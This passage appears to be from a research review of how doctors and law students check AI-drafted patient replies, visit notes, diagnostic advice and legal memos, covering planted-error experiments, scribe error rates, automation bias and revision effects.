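The doctors did correct some clear mistakes. One draft told patients that no needle goes into the eye during cataract surgery, and a doctor changed it to say that surgeons use needles for some steps. Another draft recommended six hours without food, which suits a general anaesthetic, but surgeons usually do the operation under a local one.

Doctors were less likely to correct advice that merely differed from their own. One would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but left a draft that recommended one week because it was "not completely wrong". Another said of the drafts, "It changes our mindset." A third pointed out that a hospital would want all its doctors to give the same answer. If one week is as safe as two, the patient loses nothing and may be spared some confusion, but if the doctor had learned from experience that one week was too soon, the patient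 doesn't benefit from that experience.

Doctors saved little time unless they left the draft alone. Editing a draft by hand took them 50 seconds on average, and writing an answer from scratch took 52. A busy doctor therefore has a reason to decide that a draft is good enough.

### Faulty drafts

Cataract questions have fairly standard answers, and most of those drafts were good. PcMED Project's research summary for doctors, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, describes a 2025 experiment in which Joshua Biro and colleagues tested what happens when drafts are wrong. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. The researchers had deliberately put factual errors or harmful omissions in four of the drafts.

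On average, the doctors missed the error in two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor fixed all four. According to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors missed each error. Doctors sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited. They missed 65–75% of the errors, so they must have edited 20–40% of the faulty drafts without fixing the error, which means that editing a draft is not good evidence of having checked it.

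In a survey, 90% of the doctors nevertheless agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% that they were safe to use. Doctors elsewhere have also had a lot of confidence in their own review. For *When AI Writes Back*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 physicians who had used AI drafts at a Californian health centre for at least three months. Most had no ethical concerns as long as a physician reviewed each message and controlled what was sent. One compared this to signing off a trainee's reply. Another worried that overworked medical assistants might just "point and click".

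Biro and colleagues had no group of doctors working without drafts, so we don't know how many of these mistakes the drafts caused. A doctor writing her own reply would probably not invent the same false statement, so the drafts account for most of the factual errors that got through. Omissions are harder to attribute to the drafts, because she might have left out the same thing herself. The doctors in Boston averaged only 34 words when they wrote replies without a draft, so they must have left out a good deal.

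The experiment was also small. Nobody's health depended on the replies, so the doctors may have read less carefully than they would at work. But more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, and if serious errors are rarer in a real inbox, doctors there may be less alert to them.

### What doctors do with real messages

In hospitals, doctors have used far fewer AI drafts than they would if they simply deferred to AI. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, reported use rates of 12%, 17.5% and 20% in three trials in live record systems. In the trial with the 17.5% rate, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reported that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of drafts between October 2023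 and August 2024. Use rose from 12% to 20% after the hospital system improved its instructions to the model.

Clinicians at a Dutch university hospital in Groningen used drafts more often. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) studied 919 replies by 100 clinicians over 16 weeks in 2024. The clinicians saw GPT-4's draft next to the patient's message and chose whether to start from it or a blank page. They started from the draft in 58% of cases, but the rate ranged from 21% in oncology to 100% in orthopaedics.

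Clinicians who started from a draft didn't always keep it. The researchers used a cut-off of a 10% word match to separate replies that used the draft from those in which clinicians had deleted or rewritten nearly all of it. Only 227 of all 919 replies, about a quarter, passed. Their median ROUGE-1 score, which measures word overlap with the draft, was 0.86. The cut-off is rough, though. It relied on a different overlap score, and replies below it still had a median ROUGE-1 of 0.58, so some may have kept more of the draft than the 10% figure suggests.

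In one example from Groningen, a doctor used a draft's facts but changed its advice. A patient who had recently had norovirus, a stomach bug, was due to send in a stool sample. The draft said the virus could stay in the stool for up to three weeks and recommended waiting that long. The doctor repeated the three-week figure but told the patient to wait four weeks, and explained what further tests might follow if the result was high.

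Hu and colleagues' review describes a similar pattern in San Diego, where physicians kept the drafts' pleasantries but changed the substance. Such a reply could get a fairly high overlap score even if the doctor made all the medical decisions herself.

Saving time doesn't seem to be the main reason doctors use drafts. In Groningen, replies that kept a substantial part of the draft took a median of 153 seconds, compared with 157 for replies written from scratch. The doctors spent less time writing but more time reading first. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) likewise reports longer reading times, longer replies and no change in reply time among the San Diego physicians. In the New York study, however, patients got their answers 6.76% sooner. *AI-drafted responses to patient messages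 linked to faster reply times* (Overton, 2026) describes another study that found faster replies but no reduction in clinicians' after-hours work.

### Why doctors reject drafts

Doctors may reject many drafts because the model gives an answer where they would ask a question. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman who was taking a drug for acid reflux and was worried about constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the medication might require some changes to her diet, but the physician asked whether she might be pregnant.

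Seegmiller and colleagues at Dartmouth had 146,000 pairs of patient messages and clinicians' replies from a rural health system. They trained models on about 144,000 of the pairs and drew their test messages from the rest. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while three small language models with minimal instructions did so in 2%. The models more often offered a medical assessment (89% of replies, compared with 34% for clinicians) or a treatment plan (82%, compared with 19%). When told which themes to consider, the models asked about symptoms in 26% of replies. Larger models may do better without such help.

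The researchers compared AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written independently, and used another model to estimate how much editing would turn one into the other. The best systems would have saved about 25% of the editing, about as much as a colleague's reply would have saved. No clinician in the study edited an AI draft, although the university's news release gives the impression that doctors were doing so in a working patient portal.

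These estimates suggest how different two sensible replies can be, but they probably overstate how much doctors would edit. A doctor might have to rewrite three quarters of a draft to match the reply she would have written, yet still be willing to send most of it as it stands. In the Indian experiment, doctors left more than three quarters of drafts unchanged when they could edit them by hand.

### Choosing which drafts to use

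The low use rates are good evidence that doctors don't defer to every AI draft. In most cases, doctors who could easily have used the draft wrote their own reply instead. The simulations could not show this in the same way. In Boston, for example, participants had to edit every draft, including those that a doctor at work would have thrown away.

But doctors who reject most drafts might still accept the rest too easily. A doctor who discards 80 of 100 drafts because they are too long may not look closely at the advice in the other 20. She may not have read the drafts she didn't use. The New York system produced drafts for all messages, including the 80% that received no reply, so drafts there often went unused because no one replied to the message. A rejected draft could also influence a doctor who has read it, by suggesting a diagnosis or making the problem seem less urgent.

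Similarity scores are also hard to interpret because clinicians choose which drafts to use. Suppose a doctor receives 100 drafts, and 25 of them contain the advice she would have given anyway. If she uses only those 25, her replies will closely match the drafts, although no draft has changed her mind. A hurried colleague who uses 25 drafts and accepts whatever advice they contain could get the same score.

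In Groningen, replies that doctors started from a blank page had a median ROUGE-1 of 0.16 when compared with the drafts they had turned down, against 0.86 for replies that started from a draft. This gap doesn't measure the effect of the drafts, because doctors presumably chose the drafts that suited them, and the researchers calculated the 0.86 only for replies that kept enough of the draft's text. Both kinds of selection raise the score, whether or not the drafts changed anyone's advice.

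Counting edits doesn't show whether clinicians kept the draft's judgment either, because many edits have nothing to do with medicine. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Poursoltan and colleagues of the changes physicians made to AI drafts. Messages about clinical interpretation took the most time each, but scheduling edits were so frequent that they took the most time overall. A doctor who corrected the appointment date in every draft would have a high edit count even if she never questioned the medical advice.

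A hospital could learn more by showing clinicians drafts for a random selection of messages and comparing the advice in the final replies. The San Diego study made a similar comparison. In it, 25 physicians got the tool immediately, 27 got it later, and 70 others served as a comparison group. But the study measured time, reply length and the physicians' opinions of the tool, not the advice they gave.

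### Newer models and patients' health

Most of these hospital studies used GPT-4 in 2023 or 2024, and newer models write better drafts. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages without knowing which system had written them. Drafts from Epic's built-in tool averaged 2.95 out of 5 for quality. Drafts from two systems run by the hospital averaged 4.27 with GPT-4.1 and 4.39 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the clinicians thought these would need much less editing. Both models are well behind the best available in late 2026.

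The use rates from 2023 and 2024 may therefore reflect weak drafts more than careful checking by doctors. Doctors should use more drafts as the drafts improve, so a rising use rate could reflect justified reliance, weaker checking or both. The Cao study doesn't show how closely doctors would check the better drafts, because its clinicians were rating drafts rather than sending replies to patients.

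We also know little about how drafts affect patients' health, though there is some evidence about what patients like. In one survey covered by Hu and colleagues' review, 1,455 people on a patient advisory committee preferred lightly edited AI replies to replies written by physicians, although they were slightly less satisfied when told that AI was involved. But a patient can be pleased with a warm, detailed reply even if it fails to tell her to go to hospital when she needs to.

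Clinicians who compare replies don't always prefer the AI's. In *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications*, clinicians graded 157 replies by a care team and 157 by an AI system. They rated the care team's replies more complete, correct and clear, and the AI's more empathetic.

Measuring serious harm directly would take a large trial. If 1 in 1,000 unaided replies led to serious harm and using drafts raised that to 2 in 1,000, a trial would need about 23,500 replies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The Groningen study had 919 replies in total. A smaller trial could instead measure how quickly patients with urgent symptoms are seen, since the Boston doctors found that the most dangerous drafts were usually wrong about urgency.

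## How well do clinicians check AI-written visit notes and diagnostic suggestions?

Visit notes should be among the easier AI drafts to check, because the reviewing doctor took part in the conversation they describe. But researchers have mostly counted the errors in drafts or the words clinicians changed, and we know much less about the errors that remain after a clinician signs the note. Experiments with diagnostic advice test clinicians' checking more directly, although most use invented patients.

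### How a conversation becomes a note

An ambient scribe records the visit, often through an app on the clinician's phone. Speech recognition turns the recording into a transcript, and a language model selects what is medically relevant, identifies who said it and places it in the note. For *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, where the tool drafts up to four sections: the history of the illness, the physical examination, the test results, and the assessment and plan. Clinicians choose which of these sections to insert into the record.

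Errors can enter at each step. The Irvine clinicians described drafts that misspelled chemotherapy drugs and one that recorded a spouse's transplant history as the patient's. Another draft included a discussion of someone else's chemotherapy because a nurse had come into the room to talk about it.

AI scribes also miss anything that isn't said aloud. Most can't read the patient's record, and they can't see a patient point to a sore elbow. Some clinicians have started describing what they see so that the software can record it. One says things like "It looks like there's a rash on your right arm" when a patient points to it. The tool can therefore change how clinicians talk during a visit, before there is any draft to review.

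### Noticing what is missing

If a draft wrongly states that a patient takes methotrexate, the doctor can question the claim when she reads it. But if the draft leaves out a scan that she and the patient discussed, she has to remember it unprompted, perhaps after seeing six other patients. Maxim Topaz, who studies AI and nursing at Columbia University, made a similar point in an article carried by The Hospitalist, a medical news site. He said omissions are harder to spot than fabrications because the rest of the note still reads coherently.

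Clinicians at Irvine often had to add "pertinent negatives", the symptoms a patient said they did not have. These are easy to overlook because they describe something that didn't happen, but if a note on a breathless patient doesn't mention chest pain, the next doctor can't tell whether the patient denied it or nobody asked.

AI systems that check notes have the same difficulty. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports better results when a model checked facts from the visit one by one against the note than when it was asked what was missing. A doctor could do the same with a short list jotted down during the visit, although writing it would take some of the time the scribe saves.

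### The pilot at UC Davis

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in the summer of 2024. Thirty-one volunteer physicians used an AI scribe to draft 7,545 notes. They assessed 356 of the drafts for four kinds of error and rated how much harm each error could do if left uncorrected. In the table, serious errors are those the physician rated 4 or 5 out of 5.

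| Type of error | Drafts affected, out of 356 | Drafts with a serious error of this type |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination (the model made something up) | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Wrong inclusion (real talk from the visit, misattributed or out of place) | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had at least one serious error. One included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which the doctor had not proposed. Another wrongly listed a patient as having diabetes, and a third left out a CT scan that the doctor had discussed.

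At a rate of 5.3%, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts would have contained a serious error. A typical physician in the pilot, with 169 notes, would have had to catch about nine in two months. That is enough to matter, but because most drafts have no serious error, a reader may stop expecting one, as with other mostly reliable systems.

The true error rates may be higher. The physicians judged their own visits from memory, typically about four hours later, and could report only the errors they noticed. To report omissions, they had to say whether the draft left out anything they would have included if they had written the note without AI, which may be hard to judge after reading a fluent draft.

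Taylor and colleagues did not report how many of these errors remained in the signed notes, but they did report that physicians changed a median of 9.0% of words and left 14.9% of notes unedited. The abstract presents these figures as covering all the AI-drafted notes, but because of technical problems, the scribe's vendor could supply them for only 960, or about one in eight.

### What a low edit rate can show

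A 9% edit rate means that most of the draft's wording ended up in the record, but physicians may still have checked the other 91%. In the assessed sample, they had no concerns about 68% of drafts, so a doctor who signs 15% of her notes unchanged may be reading every one of them.

The rate doesn't show that they checked, either, since it counts a corrected dose and a reworded phrase alike.

It is similarly unclear whether physicians checked the 143 notes they left unedited. If they had chosen at random which notes to leave alone, about eight of these would have contained a serious error, whereas none would have if they had read all their notes and left alone only the good ones. Comparing the 143 notes with the recordings would show which is closer to the truth.

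The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one Davis physician to 69.3% for another. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) also found that individual habits explained more of the variation in editing than specialty did, and identified a small group of clinicians who changed very little. These clinicians may care less about style or may be checking less, since it seems unlikely that they received much better drafts than everyone else. A hospital could start to find out by auditing their notes.

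### What clinicians change

Much of the editing concerns medical content. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the same Irvine group examined 713 edited passages from 200 notes by 73 clinicians. Forty percent of the edits involved tests, procedures or orders, 30% involved symptoms, 27% medications and 26% diagnoses, and some edits fell into more than one category. However, the researchers chose only notes that clinicians had edited and didn't check whether the final versions were correct.

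Some edits change how certain a note sounds. For example, clinicians replaced "due to" with "likely due to", and one changed a diagnosis of dermatomyositis, a disease of the skin and muscles, to a suspected drug reaction after a negative blood panel. An interviewee complained, "I say 'possibly this'… and the AI writes it as if it's definitive." In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026), which compared drafts with final notes, clinicians also added hedges more often than they removed them.

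Clinicians' hedging of overconfident diagnoses is some of the better evidence that they resist a draft's framing, because such a diagnosis could mislead the next doctor and a spelling check would not find it. But the interviews suggest that clinicians had mixed motives, so an edit can change a note's medical content without correcting a mistake. Clinicians also hedged to protect themselves legally, and one who treats cancer patients described adding details about consent "just to be able to bill".

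### Checking drafts against a recording

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) checked AI-written notes against transcripts instead of relying on memory. They ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. Most of the consultations were recordings with actors as patients or scripted scenarios. AI models searched the notes for possible errors, and each one then went through two more AI reviews, which used the full transcript to try to refute it. By this standard, 31.3% of the notes contained at least one error. The rate fell to 24.8% when invented names, sexes and dates were excluded. A scribe connected to the patient's record might have avoided some of these.

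Some of the errors would be hard to catch from the note alone. Two products recorded physical examinations in their notes on telephone consultations. In another case, a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to a question about allergies, and the note listed an aspirin allergy. A doctor who later read that note might withhold aspirin, a standard emergency treatment for a suspected heart attack.

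The Davis physicians found serious errors in only 5.3% of drafts, but this figure and Fox and colleagues' total are not comparable enough to show that the physicians missed most such errors. The products and patients differed, and Fox and colleagues' total was not limited to errors that a treating physician had rated as serious. The strictness of the review also matters a great deal. When Fox and colleagues kept the model and the evidence the same but gave the model more lenient instructions for confirming an error, the share of suspected errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the notes they re-examined had an error. The two studies' results are close on omissions, where they are most comparable. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of notes, compared with 18% at Davis.

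Clinicians also make mistakes when they write notes themselves, so error counts for AI drafts need to be compared with those for clinicians' own notes. In a Veterans Health Administration study, Ashok Reddy and colleagues had 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians write notes from recordings of five simulated primary care visits. According to UW Medicine, 30 raters scored the notes on ten aspects of quality without knowing whether a clinician or an AI had written them. The AI notes scored lower on every aspect. The gap was especially large in a case of acute back pain, where the clinicians' notes averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3. Background noise and face masks made the AI notes worse.

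The rating scale is a weak point. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study of emergency notes in which two ratings of the same note on the scale's original version had a correlation of only 0.07. Six raters scored each note in the veterans' study, which should average out some of the noise, and noise alone is unlikely to produce a gap of 23.5 points. A larger problem for judging how well clinicians check AI notes is that the clinicians in the study wrote their own notes and never edited the AI's. Taylor Anderson, an informatics physician who has tested scribes, told Federal Practitioner that no current research examined the edited note "that would actually go into the chart".

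### What the scribe trials left out

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a randomized trial whose main outcome was time, not how scribes affect signed notes. The researchers assigned 238 physicians to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, its rival Nabla, or no scribe for two months. Compared with having no scribe, Nabla cut the time physicians spent in notes by 9.5%, while DAX made no clear difference. Surveys suggested that both tools reduced burnout and workload.

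The trial measured accuracy only by asking physicians, who reported "occasionally" finding clinically significant inaccuracies. It didn't compare signed notes with what happened in the visits. That comparison would have been valuable, because the notes of physicians without a scribe would have shown how often doctors omit things or get them wrong unaided. The time saved is also hard to interpret, because a physician may spend less time in her notes by typing less, reading less carefully, or both.

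Reviewing an AI scribe's draft is also a different task from checking a dictated note. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, distinguishes transcription, which must be faithful to what was said, from creating the record, which requires judgment about what is relevant and what can safely be left out. A doctor who dictates a note has already made those choices, so she mostly checks for misheard words. When an ambient scribe drafts the note, she has to judge the model's choices about what to include.

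*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested an AI system that interviewed simulated patients, then drafted a note with possible diagnoses, a plan and a message to the patient. Primary care physicians reviewed the drafts and accepted the message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of cases. They often edited the notes, mainly to shorten them. Independent evaluators found no significant improvement in the diagnoses or plans after the edits. The drafts may have needed little improvement, or the physicians may have focused on length and missed important faults. The researchers would have needed to plant known errors in the drafts to tell which explanation was right.

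### What wrong advice does to a diagnosis

For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned half the physicians to get recommendations with no errors. The other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

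Physicians could choose whether to read the recommendations, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% in each group did. Three other physicians, who didn't know which group each answer came from, scored the diagnoses, the supporting and opposing evidence, and the proposed next steps. The group given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and the group given some faulty advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). First-choice diagnoses also scored lower in the group given some faulty advice, at 76.1% compared with 90.5%.

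The result is strong evidence that doctors do worse with bad AI advice than with good AI advice, even when they have training. Because both groups had AI, the trial doesn't show whether doctors do worse with AI than without it. That comparison would have required a third group working alone.

The gap may not all be automation bias, although the researchers describe it that way. Suppose these physicians would have scored 75% unaided. One who recognised and ignored every faulty recommendation would still score about 75% on the three cases with faulty recommendations, instead of 84.9%, because she would have no good advice to help her. Her average over all six cases would be about 80%. Nearly five of the 11.6 points between the groups' raw averages would then come from lacking good advice, and the rest from following bad advice.

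The trial's figures can also give a rough idea of when AI advice would do more harm than good. Assume that both groups did equally well on the three cases where both had sound advice. The entire loss then fell on the other three, where the average score must have been 61.7%, or 23.2 points lower. If a share *p* of the AI's advice is faulty in the same way, the expected score is

score with AI = 84.9 − 23.2*p*

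Physicians who would score 75% unaided would still gain from the AI until about 43% of its advice was faulty, while those who would score 83% would start to lose at about 8%. These are rough estimates, because physicians who noticed an error in one case may have trusted the AI less in the others, and people tend to check less when errors are rare. But they show how bad advice can do a lot of harm even when the AI helps overall.

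Trials that compare doctors with and without AI have had mixed results. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomized study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well on its own. A later trial found a modest improvement. If a model outperforms the doctors who consult it, some of them are presumably rejecting good advice, which is the opposite of automation bias.

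Experience seems to protect clinicians somewhat against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms after seeing a category they believed a new AI product had suggested. The researchers had made up the suggestions. Accuracy was 79.7% among inexperienced radiologists when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. In the sentencing experiments, by contrast, seniority gave judges little protection.

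Even so, the very experienced radiologists got more than half of those mammograms wrong. The experiment was unusually likely to mislead them, because the first ten suggestions were all correct and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. They also only had to accept or reject a category. A radiologist approving a full AI-written report would also have to look for findings it leaves out, much like a doctor reviewing a visit note.

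### When an AI report left no visible trace

The best evidence that AI drafts don't strongly sway clinicians' judgment comes from two busy hospitals in western China. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,069 patients either to talk to a chatbot before seeing a specialist or to see the specialist directly. After a conversation of about three and a half minutes, the chatbot wrote a report for the specialist with the patient's history, one to three possible diagnoses, and suggested tests and treatment. For the other patients, the specialist saw only their age and sex.

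The reports shortened consultations, which averaged 3.14 minutes when patients had used the chatbot on their own and 4.41 minutes when they hadn't used it. To see whether the reports had also changed decisions, the researchers took 876 of the specialists' clinical notes and trained a classifier to tell which patients had used the chatbot, but it couldn't (F1 = 0.57, P = 0.81).

The F1 score combines precision, the share of notes labelled "chatbot" that really were, with recall, the share of chatbot notes that the classifier found. About 66% of the 876 notes came from patients who had used the chatbot. Someone labelling them by tossing a coin would have a precision of about 0.66 and a recall of 0.5, so the F1 score would be

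2 × 0.66 × 0.5 / (0.66 + 0.5) ≈ 0.57

The classifier therefore did no better than a coin. The number of diagnoses, tests and treatments in the notes didn't differ significantly either.

This looks very different from the Boston experiment, in which oncologists' edited replies had much the same content as GPT-4's drafts. One likely reason is that the Chinese specialists never edited the AI's text. The researchers showed them the report on the patient's phone so that they couldn't copy it. The specialists read it for about 15 seconds and later wrote their own notes, so the AI's wording and structure could not easily end up in the record.

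The specialists also had the patient in front of them. If the report suggested an ulcer, they could ask another question or press on the patient's abdomen. The doctors in the Boston and Pakistani experiments had only written cases, so they could do neither. A visit gives a doctor evidence that doesn't depend on the AI, and that may protect her judgment better than reading the AI's text more carefully would.

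But the trial doesn't rule out that the reports had an influence. The classifier compared two groups of notes, so opposite changes in individual patients' notes could have cancelled out, as with the totals in the Boston study. The notes were also sparse. The specialist's diagnosis agreed with the chatbot's in 66.7% of cases, and most of the remaining notes had no diagnosis to compare. When the specialist's note did include a diagnosis, it agreed with the chatbot's more than 90% of the time.

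That agreement could mean that the chatbot was usually right, that many of the complaints had an obvious diagnosis, or that the specialists followed its suggestions. Sixty-three of the 111 specialists named the suggestions among the report's most valuable features. The trial included no planted errors, so we can't know from it how the specialists would have responded to a wrong report. A future trial could have every patient use the chatbot but hide the report from half the doctors, then compare how often each group's diagnoses matched the chatbot's suggestions.

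## Do lawyers and judges reason differently when they start from an AI draft?

A lawyer who doubts an AI memo has to go back to the cases and documents, while a doctor can question the patient. Most experiments on AI in legal work have measured the quality of the finished document and the time it took. Those results show whether AI helps with the task, but not whether lawyers who start from a draft understand the law less well. A trial published in April 2026 came closer to testing this by letting law students use AI for one task but not for the next two.

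### Trials since GPT-4

Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, has helped run a series of these experiments, all with law students. An early paper, *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023), found that GPT-4 improved students' answers to simple multiple-choice exam questions but not to complex essay questions. With its help, the weakest students did better and the strongest did worse.

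After studying exams, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz tested office work in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). According to the newspaper The Hindu, 60 students drafted a complaint (the document that opens a lawsuit), a contract, a section of an employee handbook and a client memo, using GPT-4 for two of the four. Graders who didn't know which drafts involved AI found a clear improvement only in the contracts. Students worked faster with GPT-4 on all four tasks, taking 32% less time on the complaint.

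Two newer tools improved the quality of students' work as well as their speed. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested Vincent, which retrieves legal sources before it answers, and OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model that works through intermediate steps first. Michigan Law (2025) reports that 127 students each did six tasks, two with each tool and two with neither. Productivity rose by 50% to 130% in five of the six tasks.

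The students were poor judges of where the AI had helped. *The research synthesis* (2026), an unsigned review of research on AI and education, reports that the students rated the AI about equally helpful on all six tasks, including a non-disclosure agreement where it had no measurable benefit. People who can't tell where a draft improves their work will probably struggle to decide where to rely on it.

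Relying on an AI draft may often be reasonable, though. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, 16 US law professors wrote and answered questions about contract law, then compared anonymous answers by colleagues and AI models. They preferred the AI's answer about 75% of the time. These were short answers for students, so the result may not extend to a memo on a messy dispute.

### The Minnesota trial

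Schwarcz and his colleagues Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland and Allan Erbsen reported the 2026 trial in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*. About 100 second- and third-year students played junior lawyers at a firm. They worked on whether restrictions attached to a movable object still bind the next buyer, a subject few of them would have known.

Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, a commentary by a consultant who gave feedback on a draft of the paper, describes four tasks. Students first had up to 75 minutes to read five sources and write a synthesis memo explaining the legal rule. They then answered six multiple-choice questions without the sources. Next, they had up to 60 minutes to write a second memo applying the rule to a new client's problem. Finally, they had 20 minutes to revise the second memo.

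The researchers randomly assigned half the students to use Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for the synthesis memo. These students uploaded the sources and asked Gemini to state the rule, but they were also told to read the sources, check the output and ask follow-up questions, so the trial tested fairly careful use. Both groups had no AI for the next two tasks but had it for the revision.

The researchers predicted, and registered in advance, that students who started with AI would do worse once they lost it. *The research synthesis* reports these results:

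| Task | Who had AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis memo | Half the students | AI group scored 60% higher, a gap of 1.20 standard deviations |
| Comprehension test | Nobody | Groups averaged 3.88 and 3.86 correct answers out of six (p = 0.935) |
| Application memo | Nobody | Students who had started with AI scored 24% higher |
| Revision | Everybody | Lowest scorer gained 1.91 points, highest scorer lost 8.08 |

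The first gain was in quality. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas, an Indian law firm that has written about the trial, reports that the average student without AI was at the 25th percentile and the average student with it was at the 71st.

The comprehension result is reassuring but imprecise. A difference of 0.02 with a p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 0.25, so the margin of error is roughly half a question. The trial can rule out a collapse in understanding, but it could easily have missed a loss or gain of about a tenth.

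### Better understanding or better notes?

The researchers had expected students who had used AI to score lower on the application memo, but they scored higher. In the American Arbitration Association's podcast *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz said that AI had given students a better grasp of the rules, which then helped them when they worked without it. His evidence is that the advantage disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the synthesis memos. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* quotes him as saying that using AI well "can also make you a better lawyer".

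The results suggest a simpler explanation, that the AI group benefited more from better notes than from better understanding. According to Midwest Frontier AI, students could consult their synthesis memos while they wrote the application memo. The AI group could no longer use Gemini, but they still had a text it had helped them write. In the closed-book test, where they had only their memories, they did no better than the others. The statistical adjustment can't distinguish better notes from better understanding, because a good memo would help in either case.

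Schwarcz could still be partly right. Six multiple-choice questions may not measure how well someone understands the way rules fit together, and reading a clear memo probably teaches a student something. The researchers could test this by taking the synthesis memos away before the application task, or by giving some students in the comparison group a memo that another student wrote with AI.

The distinction matters little when a lawyer is at her desk and can consult her notes, but it matters more in court, where a judge may ask about something the memo doesn't cover. Schwarcz suggested that the benefits might extend to oral argument and client meetings, but the study did not test either.

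A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* raised a different objection, that 75 minutes was too short for the comparison group to absorb the sources and write a memo. Schwarcz replied that the sources ran to only 12 pages, that the researchers had tested the time limit beforehand, and that the comparison group used 69 minutes on average. But an average so close to the limit is hard to interpret, because students might use most of their time whether they were rushed or just diligent and motivated by the cash incentive. If many were rushed, the trial partly measured how AI helps a lawyer who can't read everything properly, though that situation is common.

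### Why did strong memos get worse?

The researchers expected AI revision to help all the students, and the weaker ones most. Instead, students with below-average application memos tended to improve them, while those with above-average memos tended to make them worse. Some of this apparent convergence on the AI's version could be a statistical effect called regression to the mean.

A top score usually owes something to a generous marker. If a second marker graded the same memo afresh, that luck would tend to disappear. Let r be the correlation between two independent markings of the same memos. Then

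expected change = −(1 − r) × (first score − average score)

If the correlation between two markings of the same memos (r) is 0.8, a memo that scored 20 points above average would be expected to lose 4 points when re-marked unchanged, and one that scored 20 points below would be expected to gain 4. Every student in the trial revised with AI, so there is no comparison group to show how large this effect was.

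Regression to the mean probably isn't the whole explanation. Luck in marking reshuffles the order of the students but doesn't bring their scores closer together, because different memos benefit from it the second time. But Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas reports that AI compressed the range of scores in the trial, and Midwest Frontier AI reports that the overall ranking did not change. The reported loss at the top was also four times the gain at the bottom. Luck alone would produce that only if the best memo was about four times as far from the average as the worst. This second piece of evidence is weaker, because *The research synthesis* is inconsistent about whether the gain of 1.91 points belongs to the lowest scorer or is an average for the weaker half.

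Convergence could explain the pattern even if strong and weak students relied on the AI equally. Suppose Gemini's version of a memo would score 60 points, and every student's final memo scores halfway between their own version and the AI's. A student who started at 50 rises to 55, and one who started at 80 falls to 70. Quality doesn't blend this neatly, but the example shows how the same reliance on AI can help a weaker writer and hurt a stronger one, who should have kept more of her own memo.

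Time pressure may explain why she didn't. Students had only 20 minutes for the revision, at the end of a three-hour session. Schwarcz speculated that tired students deferred too much to the AI. In his experience, AI makes small wording changes that blur the meaning, and writers can miss them because they already know what they meant. If he is right, time pressure and convergence are compatible explanations, since students in a hurry would accept more of the AI's version.

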